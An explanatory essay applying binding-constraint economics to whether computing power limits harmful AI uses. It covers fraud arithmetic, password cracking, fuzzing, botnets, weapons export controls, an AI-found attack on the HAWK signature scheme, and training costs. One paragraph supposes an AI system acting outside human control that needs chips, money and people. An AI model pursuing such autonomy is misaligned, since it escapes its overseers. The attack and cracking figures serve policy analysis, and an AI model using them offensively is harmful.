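# Is computing power the bottleneck for harmful uses of AI?

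## What it means for computing power to be the binding constraint

Computing power, or compute, means the chips that run AI software and the arithmetic those chips perform. Everyone who builds or uses an AI system needs some of it, including people who use AI to hack computers, commit fraud, spread propaganda, monitor a population or make a weapon. These people also need a capable model, data, skill, sometimes laboratory materials, and a way to make money from the result or get it to an audience. People disagree about which of all these inputs limits the harm, and much AI policy assumes that it is compute.

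Computing power is the binding constraint on a harmful use of AI, such as fraud or hacking, if restricting it would reduce the harm. If something else runs out first, restricting chips raises costs for universities and hospitals and leaves the harm roughly where it was. Governments have already adopted some policies whose success depends on which is true. The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) lists those controls alongside subsidies and reporting rules that also work through hardware.

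### Compute, models and tokens

AI Now Institute's *Compute and AI* notes that "compute" can mean the number of calculations a task takes, the chips alone, or the whole stack of hardware and software. The unit for counting calculations is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication in a number format that can hold very large and very small values. FLOP measures the amount of computation, and FLOP per second measures how fast it is done. A good data-centre chip of the mid-2020s performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At that rate, one chip would need more than 300 years to perform 10²⁵ operations, and ten thousand chips would need under twelve days if they never idled.

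The European Union's AI Act sets a compute threshold of 10²⁵ training FLOP, above which a model faces extra duties. A 2023 US executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set its reporting threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP, and at 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

Training is the process that creates a model. Most current models are neural networks, which are layers of simple units joined by connections, each with a numerical strength called a weight. During training, software works through an enormous number of examples and adjusts the weights whenever the output is wrong. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) reports that the main stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and that building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The most capable models at any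 given time are called frontier models.

A developer pays to train a model once and ends up with a file of weights. Anyone who has the file can run the model without repeating the training. Some developers keep the file on their own machines and let customers send in requests, so they can watch for abuse and refuse service. Others publish it as an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own hardware. Fine-tuning and distillation also let people build on a finished model at low cost, benefiting from much of the training that someone else paid for. Fine-tuning adjusts the model with a little extra data, typically using less than 1% of the compute of the original run, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Distillation trains a cheaper "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher".

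Running a trained model, which is called inference, uses compute every time. A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a common rule of thumb is that it uses two FLOP per weight for each token. A model with 30 billion weights therefore uses about 6 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per token and 6 × 10¹³ for an email of a thousand tokens. The 10²⁵ FLOP of one large training run would be enough for it to write about 170 billion such emails. Each use takes little compute, but there are a great many uses. Sastry and colleagues report an estimate from Amazon's cloud business that inference makes up 90% of its machine-learning workload. Companies commonly charge for inference by the token.

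With more inference compute, a user can generate more output, such as emails, or run more copies of a model. The user can also get better answers to hard problems, because a model does better on them when it uses more tokens to write out intermediate reasoning before it answers, or to make many attempts and keep the best.

The compute needed to reach a given capability also falls as methods improve, a trend known as rising algorithmic efficiency. GovAI's *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities* argues that, as a result, a dangerous capability appears first in the models of whoever spends the most on compute, and smaller spenders can reach it later.

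### When an input binds

The idea of a binding constraint comes from economics. In *Growth Diagnostics*, Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco (2005) considered a poor country whose government faces dozens of obstacles to growth and has the political strength to remove only a few. They advised judging each obstacle by how much growth would follow from easing it slightly, rather than by how large it looks. For instance, a country may tax foreign borrowing very heavily, but if its firms have few projects worth investing in, abolishing the tax will do almost nothing for growth.

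Hausmann and colleagues attach a multiplier, λ, to each obstacle: the gain in welfare from easing that obstacle a little, before any knock-on effects. An obstacle with a λ of zero does not bind. Economists also call this quantity a shadow price, which OPM's *Why do we need diagnostics?* defines as the change in the objective that follows from a change in the constrained input. For harmful uses of AI the "objective" is the harm, H, and one can write it as a function of six inputs:

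H = f(C, M, D, S, K, A)

Here C is compute, M the quality of the model, D data, S skill and staff time, K physical materials, and A access to a cash-out (the step that turns a crime into spendable money) or to an audience. The shadow price of compute is ∂H/∂C, the extra harm from one more unit of compute with the other five inputs held fixed. Compute is a binding constraint when this value is above zero.

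Whether computing power is the binding constraint also depends on the other five inputs. Santos and Hani argue in *Diagnosing Human Capital as a Binding Constraint to Growth* that one cannot judge whether an input binds by looking at that input alone, and their figures on schooling show why. Ghana expanded its schooling greatly after 1970, but its income per head stagnated. Thailand made less progress in schooling than Ghana or Mexico, yet its income boomed. Education was surely useful in both countries, but the value of another year of it depended on what else the economy had to put it to use.

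*Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2022 survey of more than 500 AI researchers in the United States that bears on whether compute is the binding constraint on AI research. Asked what had driven progress over the past decade, 59% strongly agreed that it was compute, more than for any other factor. But when asked what they would buy first if their budget doubled, about half said people and only about a fifth said compute. These answers are compatible because the first concerns what mattered for the field as a whole, while the second concerns how researchers would spend additional money. Researchers who already used a lot of compute, however, worried more about getting enough of it. The budget question comes close to measuring a shadow price directly, but the survey predates the boom in large language models, so its percentages are poor evidence about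 research today.

### Fixed proportions and substitution

How sharply a constraint binds depends on whether the inputs can replace one another. At one extreme they combine in fixed proportions, as in a recipe. If each unit of harm takes *a* units of compute, *b* hours of staff time and *c* bank accounts, then

H = min(C/a, S/b, A/c)

and the scarcest input decides everything. The rest have slack, an unused surplus, and a shadow price of exactly zero. At the other extreme, inputs are perfect replacements. If a machine or a clerk can write the same letter, then H = C/a + S/b, more of either always helps, and neither is indispensable. Most real cases lie somewhere between. Economists measure the position with the elasticity of substitution, which is zero for the recipe and infinite for the letter.

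AI offers several examples of one input replacing another. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes how a model trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP can reach frontier-level results if the user uses more compute at inference, through repeated attempts, longer reasoning or software that lets the model work in steps. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines whether AI that improves AI algorithms could keep accelerating progress on a fixed stock of chips, or whether compute-heavy experiments would hold it back. AI also lets compute do work that used to require trained people.

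When inputs can partly replace one another, nearly all of them have a shadow price above zero, meaning that a little more of any one would increase harm. Nearly all of them therefore count as binding, so it is more useful to measure how much harm increases when an input grows. If 1% more compute leads to close to 1% more harm, compute is the bottleneck in the ordinary sense. If it leads to only about 0.01% more harm, compute is still technically binding, but adding more makes little difference.

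Cutting an actor's compute could reduce harm even if adding compute would not increase it. An actor with a large surplus gains nothing from more compute and loses nothing from a small cut, but a cut larger than the surplus will start to limit what the actor can do. Whether a cut would reduce harm therefore depends on how large the surplus is and how much compute a government could realistically remove.

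### Necessary, binding, easy to control

People arguing about compute often conflate the claims that it is necessary, that it is binding, and that it is easy to control. Any one of these can be true without the others.

Every use of AI needs computing power, but it also needs electricity, which nobody considers the bottleneck for phishing. A scammer who has a laptop with spare capacity needs that laptop but would gain nothing from a second one, so computing power is not what limits the scam.

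An input can also be the binding constraint without being necessary. For example, a propaganda office that used to write all its posts by hand might now draft some of them with a model on a single server running at full capacity. A second server would let the office produce more posts, but with no server it could still write them by hand, more slowly.

Whether regulators can control compute is a separate question from whether attackers are short of it. Sastry and colleagues give four reasons why compute is governable. Large data centres are hard to hide, a chip's owner can stop others from using it, chips can be counted, and a few firms dominate key steps in making the advanced ones. Data, algorithms and trained models have none of these properties, since anyone can copy them easily. But all four reasons apply best to industrial quantities of compute, and Sastry and colleagues recommend exempting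 small-scale computing from these controls. A criminal whose gaming computer runs at full capacity day and night may well be short of compute, but a regulator could do little about that computer.

The legal case for compute thresholds has the same gap. Institute for Law & AI's *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) gives six reasons to use training compute as a regulatory target. It tracks performance; it is essential for training; it is objective and quantifiable; developers can estimate it beforehand; regulators can verify it afterwards; and a high threshold spares small companies and academics. The second reason is about necessity, and the last four are about convenience. Only the link to performance bears on whether more compute would mean more harm, and that link concerns what a model can do, not whether anyone succeeds in doing damage with it.

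### A fraud campaign in invented numbers

An example with invented numbers shows how the limit moves. A group runs a scam that brings in $1,000 per theft. Each theft takes 2 chip-hours (a chip-hour is one chip running for one hour) to find targets and write opening messages, 20 hours of staff time to persuade the victim, and a tenth of a bank account, since banks close each account after about ten payments. Every month the group has 1,000 chip-hours, ten people who work 160 hours each, and 30 accounts.

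The group has enough chip-hours (1,000) for 500 thefts and enough accounts for 300, but its staff can manage only 80, so it commits 80. Doubling its compute would not increase that number. One more hour of staff time is worth $50 to the group, while one more chip-hour is worth nothing. A government that tried to reduce this scam by restricting chips would have to take away more than 840 of the 1,000 chip-hours to prevent any thefts.

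Now suppose the group uses a language model for the conversations. It keeps one employee, who spends six minutes checking each case and can therefore handle 1,600 thefts a month. The limit then depends on how much compute the model uses. If each theft now takes 2.5 chip-hours in total, there is enough compute for 400 thefts, and the bank accounts become the limit, at 300. If the model uses more compute and each theft takes 10 chip-hours, there is enough for only 100 thefts, and compute becomes the limit.

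| Situation | Compute covers | Staff cover | Accounts cover | Thefts per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff talk to victims | 500 | 80 | 300 | 80 |
| The same, compute doubled | 1,000 | 80 | 300 | 80 |
| Light model replaces staff | 400 | 1,600 | 300 | 300 |
| Heavy model replaces staff | 100 | 1,600 | 300 | 100 |
| Heavy model, compute doubled | 200 | 1,600 | 300 | 200 |
| Heavy model, compute quadrupled | 400 | 1,600 | 300 | 300 |

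With the light model, thefts nearly quadruple using the same chips, and any further gain would have to come from more accounts. With the heavy model, compute strongly limits thefts until the accounts run out. The heavy model uses four times as much compute per theft, so a fourfold gain in efficiency would make it equivalent to the light one and shift the bottleneck from chips to bank accounts without any change in hardware.

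The example treats the group's inputs as fixed, which is reasonable over a month but not over a year, because the group can eventually spend less on whatever it has too much of. Suppose it can buy each input at a set price, again invented, of $2 for a chip-hour, $5 for an hour of staff time and $200 for an account. With human staff, a theft costs $124, of which compute is $4. If the price of compute doubles, the same budget pays for about 3% fewer thefts. With the heavy model, a theft costs $40.50, of which compute is $20, and the same doubling cuts thefts by a third. Over the longer run, compute matters roughly in proportion to its share of the attacker's costs, and AI can raise that share by replacing paid staff.

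### Four kinds of actor

Attackers differ in which inputs they already have. *The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) points out that the likelihood of malicious use depends on the model and on the attacker's skills, resources and intentions, which outsiders struggle to establish. It separates three questions: whether a system can do a harmful thing at all, how well it does it, and whether people use it that way in practice. Tests on a model can answer the first two. Estimating a shadow price also requires some idea of what else the attacker has, which laboratory tests rarely provide.

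A person acting alone usually lacks skill, helpers and materials. AI helps them mainly through uplift, the improvement over what they could do without it, and they may need very little compute to get it. A criminal group can hire people and rent machines, but it works for profit and has to get its money out through banks or cryptocurrency exchanges. A state tends to have plenty of staff, data and laboratories and may want to act on millions of people at once, so compute is more likely to be what it runs short of, especially if other countries refuse to sell it chips.

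The remaining case is an AI system that acts by itself, outside anyone's control. Staff and compute are separate inputs in the other three cases, but here they are nearly the same input, because the system's skill comes with the model and every additional copy needs chips to run on. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on how outsiders might detect such a system, assumes that the system would need infrastructure others could observe, but acknowledges that this could be wrong. The system would also need money, accounts and people to do physical work, unless it found a way to do without them.

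Researchers disagree widely about how closely risk tracks compute. Sastry and colleagues regard the amount of compute behind an AI system as one of the most reliable indicators of its potential impact. Puri (2026), in *Small models, big threats*, argues that models small enough for consumer hardware already pose serious risks, though he grants that the threats from surveillance and drone swarms become more severe with scale. The computer scientist Sara Hooker, quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, considers the relationship between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing".

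## What extra computing power buys an attacker without AI

One argument for treating compute as the bottleneck is that a criminal gang or hostile government could have done little harm with a warehouse of fast computers in 2010. With the same warehouse today, it could run thousands of copies of a capable model. On this argument, the danger comes from AI, and because AI runs on chips, limiting chips should limit the danger.

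The historical premise can be checked, because attackers used computers for decades before language models existed. They guessed passwords, searched for software flaws, flooded websites with traffic, mined cryptocurrency on other people's machines and sent spam, while governments simulated weapons. For each of these uses, we can ask how much more harm twice the computing power would have made possible.

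### Guessing passwords and keys

Brute-force search means trying every possibility until one works. An encryption key of n bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so each extra bit doubles the search, and doubling the hardware lets an attacker search keys one bit longer in the same time. Keys of 128 bits are common. At 10²¹ guesses a second, trying all of them would take about 11 billion years. With a thousand times more hardware, it would still take about 11 million years.

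Passwords are easier targets because people have to remember them. A well-run website stores only a hash of each password, the output of a function that is easy to compute and hard to reverse. An attacker who steals the file of hashes can guess a password, hash the guess and look for a match, repeating this as fast as the hardware allows. A keyboard has about 95 characters, so adding one random character to a password multiplies the attacker's work by about 95.

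AI chips are not especially good at cracking passwords, so an export rule aimed at them would do little to hinder it. *Do AI GPUs Make Password Cracking Faster?*, published by Specops, which sells password-security software, compares published speeds for Hashcat, a popular cracking program, on two AI chips (Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI300X) and one gaming card (Nvidia's RTX 5090). The gaming card was fastest on all five hash functions, at about a tenth of the price. On NTLM, a fast hash function found in Windows systems, it made 340 billion guesses a second, compared with 218 billion for the H200. Cracking relies on 32-bit integer arithmetic, while AI chips are designed mainly for low-precision floating-point arithmetic and moving data quickly.

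At the gaming card's speeds, trying every random password of a given length would take roughly this long:

| Length | NTLM, one card | NTLM, 1,000 cards | bcrypt, 1,000 cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 characters | 5 hours | 20 seconds | 8 months |
| 9 characters | 3 weeks | 31 minutes | 66 years |
| 10 characters | 6 years | 2 days | 6,200 years |
| 12 characters | 50,000 years | 50 years | 56 million years |

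With a thousand cards instead of one, an attacker can crack passwords about one and a half characters longer in the same time. The last column shows the effect of the website's owner switching to bcrypt, a hash function designed to be slow. The same card manages only 305,000 bcrypt guesses a second, so the switch slows the attacker by a factor of about a million. Better chips do little to offset this. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 5090 can crack an 8-digit passcode in just 3 hours* gives four hours for the previous model on the same task, so a generation of hardware lets an attacker crack passwords with only about 0.4 bits more entropy in the same time.

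Most people do not choose random passwords, so an attacker gains far more from leaked passwords than from extra chips. Specops keeps a list of 5.4 billion leaked passwords, and one gaming card could try a list of that size against a single bcrypt hash in about five hours. The attacker needs no more hardware than that if the victim reused a password on the list, but even a thousand cards will not help against twelve random characters.

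These figures hold only if the attacker has no better method than guessing. Nobody has proved that guessing is the best attack on these ciphers and hash functions, and a cleverer method could reduce their security by dozens of bits at once.

### Searching for software flaws at random

Fuzzing is the automatic feeding of random or slightly altered inputs to a program until something breaks. A crash often points to a flaw, and some flaws let an attacker take over the machine. Fuzzing seems ideal for surplus computers because it needs no human labor and can run in parallel. Since 2016, Google has fuzzed its own software and other open-source projects on more than 25,000 machines. This had found about 27,000 bugs by 2020, according to *Fuzzing* (Böhme and Falk, 2020), a study of what extra machines would add.

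Researchers ran two popular fuzzers, LibFuzzer and AFL, on almost three hundred open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time in total. They simulated larger clusters instead of renting them, dividing the recorded time of each discovery by the number of simulated machines. This assumes that twice as many machines would produce exactly twice as many inputs in the same time. Real clusters lose some time to coordination, so the method overstates what an attacker would gain from extra machines.

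Adding machines greatly sped up finding the same flaws but was much less effective at finding additional ones. On one set of test programs, 512 machines would need less than a minute to expose what took one machine 5 hours and 40 minutes. But each doubling of the machines added roughly the same number of new flaws, so steady progress required exponential growth in hardware. In a hypothetical from Böhme and Falk, Google's 25,000 machines have stopped finding anything, so Google runs 2.5 million for a month, finds five critical bugs and fixes them. An attacker who then ran the same fuzzer on 250 million machines for a month would find five more at most.

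Their explanation is a simple probability model. Suppose each random input has a probability pᵢ of triggering flaw i. After n inputs, the expected number of flaws found is

S(n) = Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ]

A flaw that one input in a million triggers will probably appear within the first few million tries. A flaw that one input in a billion triggers takes about a thousand times as many. An attacker therefore tends to find the common flaws first, and new ones become harder to find. If flaws are spread evenly across the scale of rarity, with as many between one in a million and one in ten million as between one in ten million and one in a hundred million, then every tenfold increase in the number of tries uncovers the same number of new flaws.

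Such an even spread isn't guaranteed, and some programs didn't show it. On Wireshark, a tool for inspecting network traffic, 64 machines covered no more of the program in 45 minutes than eight did. On LibXML2, a library for reading data files, coverage unexpectedly began to climb faster partway through. But the straight-line relationship between new discoveries and doublings fitted most of the programs closely.

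Harm from fuzzing grows with the logarithm of compute, so the shadow price ∂H/∂C from the previous section stays positive but falls in proportion to 1/C. In the Google example, 1% more machines would yield about one hundredth of a critical bug per month. This result assumes the fuzzer stays the same. A better fuzzer, or a language model that reads the source code, would change the probabilities pᵢ, which adding machines cannot do.

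### Floods, stolen machines and spam

A denial-of-service attack sends a website so much traffic that real visitors cannot get through. The attacker needs bandwidth, the amount of data per second that their network connections can carry. An ordinary computer can fill a home internet line with its processor nearly idle, so a faster processor doesn't help. Attackers instead assemble botnets, which are networks of hijacked devices. These often include cameras and home routers, which have weak processors but each add an internet connection. Attackers also use amplification, in which they send a short request to someone else's server under the victim's forged address, and the server sends a long reply to the victim. If the reply is fifty times as long as the request, the attacker gets fifty times the bandwidth with no extra computing. Some attacks send requests that take a lot of computing to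 answer, but these exhaust the victim's processors, not the attacker's.

Illicit mining comes closest to contradicting the premise. Many cryptocurrencies reward whoever first finds a number whose hash meets a set condition, which is brute-force search by design. A thief who installs mining software on other people's machines earns

income = R × h / (h + N)

where R is the currency's total daily payout, h is the thief's guessing speed and N is the speed of all other miners together. As long as h is small beside N, doubling it doubles the income. Compute is exactly what this thief is short of.

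Mining on hijacked machines earns little, though. The software adjusts the difficulty of the puzzle so that the total payout stays roughly steady however many machines join. In an invented example, if a currency pays out $200,000 a day and a million similar machines mine it, each earns 20 cents. A thief with a thousand hijacked machines makes about $200 a day, while their owners pay for the electricity. Bitcoin miners use chips built only for mining, so an ordinary machine competing with them earns almost nothing. If every miner's hardware doubled in speed, the thieves would earn the same as before.

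Bulk spam uses hardly any computing power. A simple program can fill in thousands of copies of a template every second. A spammer is more likely to run short of working addresses, mail servers that other providers have not yet blocked, or banks willing to process the payments. Computing power did not limit spammers, so in 1992 the computer scientists Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed to create a limit by making senders solve a small puzzle for every message. The puzzles would take an ordinary correspondent almost no computing time but a spammer a great deal.

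### Simulating weapons

Governments had more demanding uses for fast computers, and for these the United States acted as though computing power were the bottleneck. From 1949 it coordinated export controls with its allies through a committee called CoCom, and until the mid-1980s nearly every computer bound for a communist country needed approval. By the 1990s regulators were setting the control threshold in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. As personal computers improved, the threshold became hard to justify, and the Commerce and Defense Departments commissioned a study from Stanford University.

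*Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995) identified three premises behind export controls on fast computers. The first is that some problems of great military importance require such computers, the second is that hostile countries have the scientific and military means to pursue those problems, and the third is that governments can control the machines. The second premise matters because a country without those other means gains nothing from the computer.

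Nuclear weapons were the traditional justification, on the belief that designing one took enormous computing power. "This is not and never was true," Goodman and colleagues wrote. The designers of the first bombs used mechanical calculators, and a 1995 personal computer was far more powerful than anything they had. The Nth Country Project, an American experiment in the 1960s, had already produced similar evidence. According to Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb*, three people with access to a library produced a design that a weapons expert at the Livermore laboratory judged comparable in force to the Hiroshima bomb. The lack of plutonium or enriched uranium would have stopped them from building it.

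Goodman and colleagues put the requirement for more advanced, second-generation weapons at 1,500 MTOPS or more, together with data from nuclear tests. No computer of the time could calculate a nuclear explosion from fundamental physics alone, so designers adjusted their programs to match measurements from real ones. Without those measurements, even the fastest computer available was probably not enough.

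Supporters of the controls had a good reply in the Wisconsin Project's *Designing the Third World Bomb*. It conceded that a country could build its first bomb without a supercomputer, but argued that with one it could design more efficient warheads, and the missiles to carry them, after very few tests. Early weapons programmes had made up for weak computers by testing more. This argument treats computers and tests as substitutes, whereas Goodman and colleagues treat them as complements. Both can be right at different stages. A country with no test results cannot calibrate its simulations. Once it has results, faster computers can replace some or all of the remaining tests and so help it hide its progress, as McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006) explain in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*.

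*Export Controls* (1998), a review by GAO, the auditors who work for Congress, summarises a June 1998 Department of Energy study of what fast computers would add to different countries' nuclear programmes. They would help China most, particularly under a ban on testing. Russia stood to gain less because it had already tested so much. A newcomer could produce only rudimentary weapons, for which a personal computer was adequate. India and Pakistan had both tested in May 1998, and extra computing power had become more useful to them because the test data let them make better use of machines in the range of 1,000 to 4,000 MTOPS.

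Codebreaking, the other traditional justification, had weakened because separate machines can each search their own share of the possible keys. A buyer could link ordinary workstations and get much the same result as with a supercomputer. Goodman and colleagues concluded that codebreaking could no longer support a control threshold. They did find work that needed fast machines, including testing acoustic sensors, defending against anti-ship missiles and forecasting weather precisely enough for military operations. The requirements for this work clustered at around 7,000 and 10,000 MTOPS. But most of the roughly 700 Defense Department applications they reviewed needed far less than the level at which control was still feasible. They placed that level at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS in mid-1995 and expected it to pass 16,000 before 2000.

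Their evidence was incomplete. To find out how much compute each project needed, they asked engineers for the smallest machine that would be enough. Few had considered this question, because to a scientist "today's computer almost always seems barely functional". They had about three months and could interview only a small fraction of the projects. GAO also objected that they gave no empirical support for calling the machines uncontrollable, and that they had studied only American uses of fast computers, although their task included the capabilities of other countries. The government did not collect the data needed to study those capabilities. So when the administration relaxed the controls in January 1996, nobody had tested the second premise, about what else an adversary had.

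The thresholds then rose quickly. From 1996 a civilian buyer in Russia or China could import computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS without a licence, and a military buyer just under 2,000. In August 2000 the limit became 28,000 for both. By then, people had linked readily available components into clusters of about 70,000 MTOPS, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2000), and the auditors called the system "ineffective". Officials at the Los Alamos laboratory cautioned that running such a cluster was harder than building one. A Pentagon report judged hardware controls futile and recommended guarding the specialised military software instead, according to Nextgov's *Export limits may shift to software* (2001). In January 2002 the limit rose from 85,000 to 190,000, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2002). Two years later, most new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, McLoughlin and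 Fergusson note, about the level that had required a licence in 1996.

The controls had some value. Goodman and colleagues thought they had worked well during the Cold War, and GAO found in 1998 that Russia and China still could not readily buy machines above 2,000 MTOPS from other countries without restrictions. Exporters illegally sent 17 computers to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory, which suggests that the laboratory had a use for them. But computing power has since spread far beyond what the controls tried to prevent. A single data-centre chip of the mid-2020s performs about 5,000 times as many operations per second as the 2002 limit allowed, though at lower precision than weapons programs need. Since 1998 only North Korea has joined the countries with nuclear weapons. Treaties and sanctions explain part of that, but it still suggests that a lack of computing power was not what kept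 countries from building a first bomb.

### What a better method is worth

In July 2026 the AI company Anthropic published an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme (a method for proving who sent a message). A team that included researchers at Leiden University and the Dutch research institute CWI had designed HAWK to resist quantum computers, according to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026). HAWK was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview found, developed and verified the attack in about 60 hours, with model usage costing roughly $100,000.

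The attack effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. For the smallest version, the expected work of recovering a key fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of 2²⁶, or 67 million. An attacker using the old method would have needed 67 million times as many machines to match that speedup. At $3,000 each, $100,000 buys about 33 gaming cards, which provide only about 33 times the computing power of one card. The brute-force attacker must also repeat the whole search for every key, while the improved method works against all of them.

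The model succeeded by finding a symmetry in the lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions, where HAWK hides its key. Earlier researchers had proved that anyone who could efficiently find a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice could attack the scheme, but they had not settled whether HAWK's lattice had one that could be found efficiently. Several copies of the model worked together. One rejected the crucial idea as infeasible, but another found a way to make it work. The person supervising them had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in lattices, and mostly gave advice on project management.

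This result contrasts sharply with what brute force could offer, but it needs some qualification. Nobody had deployed HAWK, so the attack harmed no one, and the computation an attack requires still grows exponentially, which leaves the larger key sizes out of practical reach. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, observes that the attack involves no fundamentally new mathematics and that the model applied known tools more thoroughly than anyone had before. Human researchers have also made advances that brute force could not. They broke SIKE, an earlier candidate for a quantum-resistant standard, with an attack that took an hour on a laptop. Attackers with spare computing power had long lacked better methods to run on it, and AI is now one way to use that power to find them.

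For about the same price, Mythos also improved an attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher for encrypting data. This version has seven rounds of scrambling instead of ten. The new attack is 200 to 800 times faster than the old one, a gain of eight to ten bits, but it is still impractical. It needs about 2⁸⁹ operations, and the attacker would have to get 2¹⁰⁵ messages of their choice encrypted, which is impossible. In the first runs, the model gave up because it considered the task hopeless. More chips would not have changed that, but a message from a researcher urging it to keep trying did. It then produced a billion tokens over about a week, after which two researchers spent nearly a month making sure the attack was correct. Compute was plentiful throughout, but the work was limited by a lack of direction at the start and a shortage of expert attention at the end.

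### From complement to bottleneck

The premise survives fairly well. Without AI, extra compute bought attackers a bit of key length here and a few more software flaws there. The main exceptions were mining, where harm does rise in proportion to hardware but stays small for each machine, and weapons design in countries that already had test data. Add a capable model, and the same chips can find a weakness that two years of expert review had missed. Compute and AI are therefore complements, meaning that more of one raises the value of the other. With C for compute and M for the quality of the model, as before, this says that

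∂²H/∂C∂M > 0

If a better model increases the harm each extra chip can do, then extra chips increase the harm a better model can do to the same degree, because ∂²H/∂C∂M equals ∂²H/∂M∂C for any smooth function H (harm) of C (compute) and M (model quality). This symmetry means the interaction can't show which input is scarcer, so it doesn't establish that compute is the bottleneck. Even when inputs combine in fixed proportions, which makes them the strongest complements, adding more of the one in surplus has no effect.

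Complementarity does suggest that better models make each chip more useful to attackers, much as test data made computers more valuable to India and Pakistan. As attackers get those models, compute may become a bottleneck where it was not one before. Whether it already is one depends on how much compute a given harm requires and how much the attackers have. In July 2026 a criminal group with $1 million could have paid for the HAWK attack ten times over. But without access to a model as capable as Mythos, which Anthropic had not released to the public, the group would have spent the money on more gaming cards and gained another few bits.

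## Training: the computing power needed to create a dangerous capability

In July 2026, a criminal group with $1 million could not buy access to Mythos, but it could rent chips and try to train its own model. That model's abilities would depend on how capability grows with training compute. The faster the cost of a given capability falls, the sooner $1 million would be enough to match Mythos.

### From training compute to prediction error

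A language model is first trained to predict the next token in existing text, a stage called pretraining. Developers track its error as the loss, which is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the token that actually came next. Perfect prediction would give a loss of zero. At a loss of 1.94, the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among seven equally likely tokens. This number of tokens is called the model's perplexity, and it equals e raised to the power of the loss.

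Scaling laws are formulas that predict the loss from the size of the model and the amount of training data. Gupta and Reddie (2026), in *The LLM Mirage*, trace them to researchers at Baidu, who found that performance improves along a regular curve, a power law, as models and datasets grow. OpenAI extended the finding to transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. In 2022 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, fitted the version now in common use while working on a model named Chinchilla:

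L(N, D) = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

N is the number of parameters (weights), and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that remains however large N and D become, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the penalty for too small a model, and the third is for too little data. DeepMind's fit gave E = 1.69, A = 406, B = 411, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Later refits of the same data gave somewhat different constants, and a new body of text needs its own fit.

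The compute bill follows from the same two numbers:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × N × D

Running a model takes two FLOP per weight per token. Training adds a backward pass, in which software calculates how much each weight contributed to the error. This takes about four more FLOP, for a total of about six. Chinchilla had 70 billion weights and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so its training took about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP. The formula gives it a loss of 1.94.

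A developer gets the lowest loss for a given compute budget C by scaling weights and data roughly in proportion. The part of the loss that training can remove, L − E, then falls in proportion to C⁻⁰·¹⁵, so halving it takes a hundred times the compute. Returns diminish steeply, though less steeply than with random fuzzing, and small improvements in loss have often come with large improvements in what a model can do.

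Developers can train a smaller model on more data with little loss in performance. With 10²⁵ FLOP, they can train a model with 290 billion weights on 5.8 trillion tokens, or one with 29 billion weights on 58 trillion tokens. The formula gives losses of 1.85 and 1.86, but the smaller model costs a tenth as much to run. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, say that frontier developers go this far, using up to 100 times as much data as the formula recommends for a model's size. An expensive training run can therefore produce a fairly small model that others could run on cheap hardware if someone leaked or published its weights.

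### What a frontier run costs in 2026

The largest training run with a public estimate is that of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, which used about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. This figure comes from the data site Our World in Data, which draws on a database kept by the research institute Epoch AI. Training compute has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010 for notable models, according to Our World in Data, and about fivefold a year since 2020 for frontier language models, according to Epoch AI. Astra may not be the largest, because about half of the notable models have no figure, including many of the newest leading ones. When developers don't publish the compute they used, Epoch AI estimates it from details such as the hardware and how long they used it, as Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* explains.

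To turn FLOP into dollars, Epoch AI divides by the speed that the chips actually achieve and multiplies by the hourly price:

cost = FLOP / (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

The table is based on Epoch AI's figure for peak chip speed, 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, and on the assumptions that the chips achieve 40% of that speed and rent for $2 an hour.

| Training run | FLOP | Chip-hours | Cost |
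|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla (2022) | 5.9 × 10²³ | 0.4 million | $0.8 million |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 2.3 million | $4.6 million |
| The EU's threshold | 10²⁵ | 7 million | $14 million |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | 9.4 × 10²⁶ | 660 million | $1.3 billion |

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, reported 2.8 million chip-hours for V3's final run, or $5.6 million at the same hourly price, so the method's estimate in the second row is close but somewhat low. The estimate for Astra is probably too high, since newer chips do more work per dollar. *The price of the frontier* (Poleg) charts Epoch AI's cost estimates up to July 2026, before Astra's release. In those estimates, the most expensive run cost hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times as much as GPT-4 in 2023.

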